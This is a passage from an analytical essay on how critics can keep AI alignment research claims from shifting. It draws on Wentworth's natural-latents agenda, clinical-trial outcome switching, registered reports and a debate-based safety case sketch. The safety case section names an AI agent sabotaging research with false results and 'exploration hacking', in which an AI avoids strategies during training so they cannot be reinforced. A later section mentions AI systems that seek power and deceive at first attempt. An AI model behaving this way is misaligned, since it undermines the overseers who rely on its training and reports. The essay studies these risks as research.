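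Wentworth was clear about such limits when an evaluator from the Long-Term Future Fund questioned him about a grant application. In the published conversation, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, the evaluator pointed out that an AI might have no suitable internal variables, since it could be a huge table of stored answers. Wentworth agreed. He had some reasons to expect suitable variables in practice, but called them "a separate story".

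The evaluator also offered a counterexample in which you carve your social security number into two oak trees. Somebody could then recover the number from any sample of oaks that leaves out only one, so it would seem to be part of the concept of an oak. Wentworth answered that the condition should hold even when more than one tree is left out, which excludes the number, and that he usually wanted this stronger version anyway. By Næss's test, this is a clarification because it rules out a case that the looser wording allowed. Wentworth also volunteered that if you carved the number into enough oaks, it really would become part of the concept.

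When the evaluator asked how the work would help to prevent a catastrophe, Wentworth gave a chain of conditional steps. Researchers look for such variables in neural networks and check whether they match human concepts. If more powerful AIs still have variables that meet the conditions, the concepts carry over to them. If researchers can build alignment methods out of these concepts, those methods should carry over too. The funding request therefore depends on much more than the theorem, but it needs only a reasonable chance that the rest of the chain will work. An answer to the third step should look like this, although neither Wentworth nor the evaluator put a probability on any part of the chain.

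At the end of 2025, Wentworth called natural latents "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory" and described the search for the next piece as wide open. He still had no general account of how minds represent abstractions, which had been one of the reviewers' main objections. He also had no general account of how to find the laws that connect high-level variables, and he understood even less about how neural networks come to represent the structure of the world. The reviewers had quoted and doubted an earlier statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down". The update is far more modest and doesn't mention that figure. The agenda also remains small, with an estimated one to ten full-time staff according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

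A critic can warn against a motte-and-bailey before anyone commits one, as one reader of the update did. Wentworth's plan depends on being able to redirect an AI's search towards a new goal. The reader accepted that you could probably get a human mind to work on an unfamiliar problem for ten minutes, but not that you could write a new lifelong goal into it, and wrote that arguing from the first claim to the second would be a motte-and-bailey. Another reader defended redirection by arguing that people can plan for imaginary goals about as well as for their own. The first reader largely agreed about short periods, but doubted that any small change to a person's mind could keep them working on one mathematical problem for 50 years alone on an island. After a few hours of thought, the first reader was somewhat less doubtful.

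### Where the procedure fails

Supporters of the same agenda may defend different claims. Omohundro and Ammann defended different versions of guaranteed safe AI, and supporters of natural abstractions disagree about what would refute the hypothesis. The critic can attribute each answer to the person who gave it, but shouldn't combine the answers into a position that nobody holds. If co-authors disagree about what a sentence they both signed means, the critic can fairly report that it has no agreed meaning.

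Some proponents decline to answer. OpenAI didn't respond when Kahn asked about its computing pledge, and Conjecture's leaders declined to go through their critics' assessment point by point. A formal dialogue can have a rule against this, but nobody has to answer a stranger's questions about their research. Proponents may be busy, or a lawyer may have advised them to say nothing, so their silence isn't a concession. The critic can still publish the possible readings of the claim, note that the proponent was asked and didn't reply, and use the budget to work out which reading would justify the money requested.

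Vagueness is harder to notice when a claim includes a number. Wentworth's 80 per cent chance that a particular statement was false is informative, because a proof or a counterexample could settle it. "80% nailed down" sounds just as exact, but nobody had listed the parts of the finished theory, so there was nothing to take 80 per cent of. Asking for numbers can easily produce more figures like the second. A critic who splits a claim into parts can also miss the overall impression it gives. Looking back, one of the three reviewers was proud of the nine subclaims but regretted not communicating their main disagreement more clearly. The reviewer and Wentworth hadn't seemed to disagree much in the comments, yet the reviewer still found his writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than their own view.

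The procedure is also slow. The two theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote out full proofs. Soares questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours and still gave up on a complete review. A developer who has to write a safety case does some of this work in advance, but the critic of an ordinary research agenda usually starts with many separate posts.

Whether the full procedure is worthwhile depends on how much is at stake. Suppose it takes 100 hours at £60 an hour, for a total of £6,000, and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping a grant that would have achieved nothing. It saves £50,000 on average for a £500,000 grant, but only £2,000 for a £20,000 grant. The donor of the smaller sum would do better to write down two readings of the most important sentence and ask the applicant by email which one the money is for.

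## What stops a stated claim from shifting later?

A critic depends less on getting an answer from a proponent if the proponent has already stated the claim publicly, in a form that is hard to reinterpret. Medicine has tried this on a large scale, and researchers found that a public record made shifts easy to prove but didn't prevent them.

### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

In many countries, the law requires researchers to register the outcomes they will measure before a clinical trial begins. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work on any one outcome. If researchers measure 14 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is

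1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each trial's published outcomes with those in the research plan or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that let researchers change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

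The published reports correctly included 76 per cent of the trials' 97 main outcomes and 55 per cent of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials broke the guidelines. The team didn't judge anyone's motives or whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions, but it cited eight earlier studies in which such changes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

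The team then sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, at first online only |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online only |

The *New England Journal* told Goldacre and colleagues that it found parts of CONSORT useful but had never required authors to comply. This resembles a retreat to the motte, but the endorsement appeared on CONSORT's own list, and Goldacre and colleagues don't show that the journal itself had promised more. The journal also said that any interested reader could compare the documents. Even with practice, the team needed one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* both said they lacked the space to report every registered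 outcome, although their trial reports averaged 4.1 and 2.9 undeclared new outcomes, respectively.

The journals formally corrected only two of the 58 papers, and one of those corrections only changed a statement about sharing the research plan. Without the registries, though, nobody could have counted the missing outcomes or shown that others had been added. Goldacre and colleagues followed their own rule by disclosing two outcomes they added to their study after it had begun.

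### Accepting a paper before the results are in

Some psychology journals remove the reward for shifting a claim by offering registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

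Good guesses alone can't easily explain the 96 per cent. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of finding one that isn't there. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 per cent of studies would support theirs. The 44 per cent is what you would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true:

0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44

Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, false positives or both. But researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format, and those who chose registered reports may have been testing riskier ideas. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, wrote that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

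### What could an alignment institute register?

The invented institute could register a test of its tools in advance. An outside team would plant goals in ten models, and the institute would commit to running its tools once and counting eight discoveries as success. This would give "finds hidden goals" a single meaning and so block the first of the five routes, which relies on a word with two senses.

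Much alignment research doesn't fit this format, which suits drug trials because they have a known treatment, a measurable outcome and an end date. Wentworth couldn't have registered a theorem about natural latents before he had thought of the concept. No experiment on today's models can test a promise about superhuman AI, so the simplest way to evade registration is to register a modest claim and advertise the ambitious one. The institute could report its registered test perfectly and still run the old advert.

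Researchers can also leave room to shift a claim later by registering several versions of it. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and one research plan.

### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Unlike a trial registration, it covers every step from the evidence to that claim. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one for an AI agent that is slightly more capable than people and that an AI company uses for its own research. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

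To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. One AI argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a model that imitates human judges helps decide which of them to reward. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, both should learn to be honest. The full argument has many branches, and this is one of them:

| Part of the argument | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting |
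| Subclaim | It rarely makes mistakes |
| Subclaim | Any AI that plays the debate game nearly as well as possible rarely makes mistakes |
| Subclaim | A complete debate, covering every argument and counterargument, would usually reach the truth |
| Subclaim | The simulated judges assess arguments competently |
| Subclaim | The human judgements they imitate contain little systematic error |
| Evidence | Trial debates in fields like mathematics, where people can check the answer |
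| Defeater | People who judge well in mathematics may judge badly where nobody can check |

A defeater is a possible fact that would undo the argument. If this one is true, the evidence no longer supports the lowest subclaim, which weakens the support for every claim above it. The company could retreat to saying that its judges are reliable in mathematics, but anyone could then see that the top claim, about AI research, had lost part of its support.

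Buhl and colleagues also define their terms. In their safety case sketch, "honest" means giving correct answers, which is stricter than the everyday sense, since an honest person can be wrong. So a safety case, like a registered test, mainly stops a claim from shifting between two senses of the same word.

They are equally open about what is missing, and leave some of the evidence boxes blank. One problem is "exploration hacking", in which an AI avoids trying certain strategies during training so that the training can't reinforce them. They believe this is the main obstacle to successful training, but call that belief "mostly a hunch", and they don't know how to get good evidence that an AI isn't doing it. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The diagram shows which claims depend on the missing evidence, so a reader can see how much such an admission matters,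 which might be unclear in an ordinary paper.

The top claim in the sketch also depends on four main claims: that training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, that good play means correct answers, that this continues once the AI is in use, and that the setting can tolerate a few mistakes. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 66 per cent. Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false to keep the sketch readable, and say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities.

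### When a safety case is only paperwork

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They think AI safety cases focus too much on whether a finished model is safe to release. They also criticize one template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

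Their most relevant worry is "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. They cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in support of this. They see a similar concern in the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason not to look too hard for reasons its argument might be wrong.

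The debate sketch is among the works Feakins and colleagues criticize, but some of their criticism fits it poorly. The sketch's main evidence would be a theory of how training works rather than tests on a finished model, and it gives an explicit argument linking each claim to its evidence. However, it includes little about the company that would build the agent, such as who could delay the project if the evidence looked weak.

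The limits of a safety case are easy to evade if people quote only the top claim. The sketch covers an agent in an offline data centre that the company resets after each task. If a press officer says only that "our AI has a safety case", the claim loses that setting, which is an example of hedge drift. Feakins and colleagues also want developers to keep updating a safety case until they retire the system. That is sensible engineering, but it means the claim can change, so readers need a record of earlier versions.

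### Forecasts, milestones and version histories

An institute that can't write a safety case could still use simpler ways to keep its claims from shifting. There seems to be no audit like COMPare of how well these work in alignment research, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

| Device | What the institute would publish | Route it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast or bet | "We think there is an 80 per cent chance that our tools will find eight of ten planted goals by next June" | A word with two senses |
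| Milestone with a stopping condition | "If they find fewer than six, we will return the second half of the grant" | From "this will work" to "this is worth funding" |
| Version history | Every past wording of the claim, with dates | Hedge drift, because readers can see whether the caveat was there from the start |

A forecast needs a date, a probability and somebody to decide whether it came true. Christiano said that ARC may well learn within 6 to 12 months if it is wrong. His statement has a date, but no outcome could prove it false because he said only "may well". OpenAI's superalignment goal had a deadline and a test, but OpenAI seems to have let it lapse. Proponents can also avoid risk by forecasting only easy things.

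Betting on a forecast makes both sides agree on the wording, because neither wants to lose money over an ambiguity. But a small bet is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose the director privately gives the tools a 10 per cent chance of passing the test, but publicly bets £1,000 at even odds that they will. The expected loss is £800. If the show of confidence raises the institute's chance of winning a £500,000 grant by ten percentage points, that show is worth £50,000 on average. The bet would have to be larger than £62,500 to make the bluff unprofitable.

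An institute can lose its grant if it misses a milestone. Suppose the milestone requires its tools to find at least six of ten planted goals. Good tools, with an 80 per cent chance of finding each goal, would pass about 97 per cent of the time. Poor tools, with a 30 per cent chance, would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. If the institute failed the test, it could not argue that the work was worth funding anyway, unless it had named a useful by-product in advance.

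However, a milestone gives the institute a stronger motive to cheat, whereas a registered report removes one. If the institute quietly tested its poor tools on three sets of ten models and reported only the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 14 per cent. The funder can prevent this by having an outside team keep the models and run the test. It is harder to prevent the funder from relenting, because a grant officer who chose the project may not want to admit that it failed and may accept a new milestone instead.

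Version histories are easy to keep, and they made COMPare possible. When researchers had edited a registry entry, the team recovered the pre-trial version from the registry's archive. ARIA kept its original thesis online when it revised its programme. But a history is useful only if it is complete, and job adverts often disappear once an employer has hired somebody, so a critic should save a copy. A version history also won't include what a director told a donor in private. None of these devices does much to stop people from telling different audiences different things unless the private statements become public.

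### What can a public catalogue fix?

Preventing the fourth route, in which different members of a group make different claims, requires a description of the agenda that its members share. The closest thing to one is Arb Research's yearly survey. A full entry gives the agenda's theory of change, links to critiques and a "target case", which is the hardest version of the alignment problem in which the agenda would still help. In the worst case, for example, AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people at the first attempt.

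These labels make some shifts easier to notice. In the survey, guaranteed safe AI has a worst-case target, while iterative alignment has only an average-case one. The theory of change for iterative alignment also lists about ten assumptions, including that deception at the first attempt is hard. Anyone who offers iterative alignment as protection against a skilled deceiver claims more than the entry supports. According to the entry for debate, its three aims are necessary but "probably not sufficient" for safe AGI.

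The survey also records what organisations have stopped saying. Arb Research lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and notes that the superalignment team has no named successor. It lists Conjecture's more recent "Cognitive Software" agenda as having no public technical output that year.

A proponent can reject an entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by pointing out that somebody else wrote it. The target cases are the reviewers' best guesses, and many entries are labelled "average", which the methods section doesn't define. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that their coverage of critiques is "likely severely lacking". Someone from the research company AE Studio reported in a comment on the review that the entry on the company's work gave invented titles for three of its outputs and cited a critique that doesn't seem to exist.

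Comparing editions can mislead too, because an agenda's disappearance from the list doesn't show that anyone has abandoned it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* left out an agenda from the year before, and the reviewers put it back after a researcher noticed.

Proponents would find it much harder to disown an entry they had approved. Arb Research came close to getting such approval in 2025, when it asked 50 researchers for a quick review of their own areas. It thanks many reviewers by name but doesn't say who approved which entry, so a critic still can't hold any of them to the wording.
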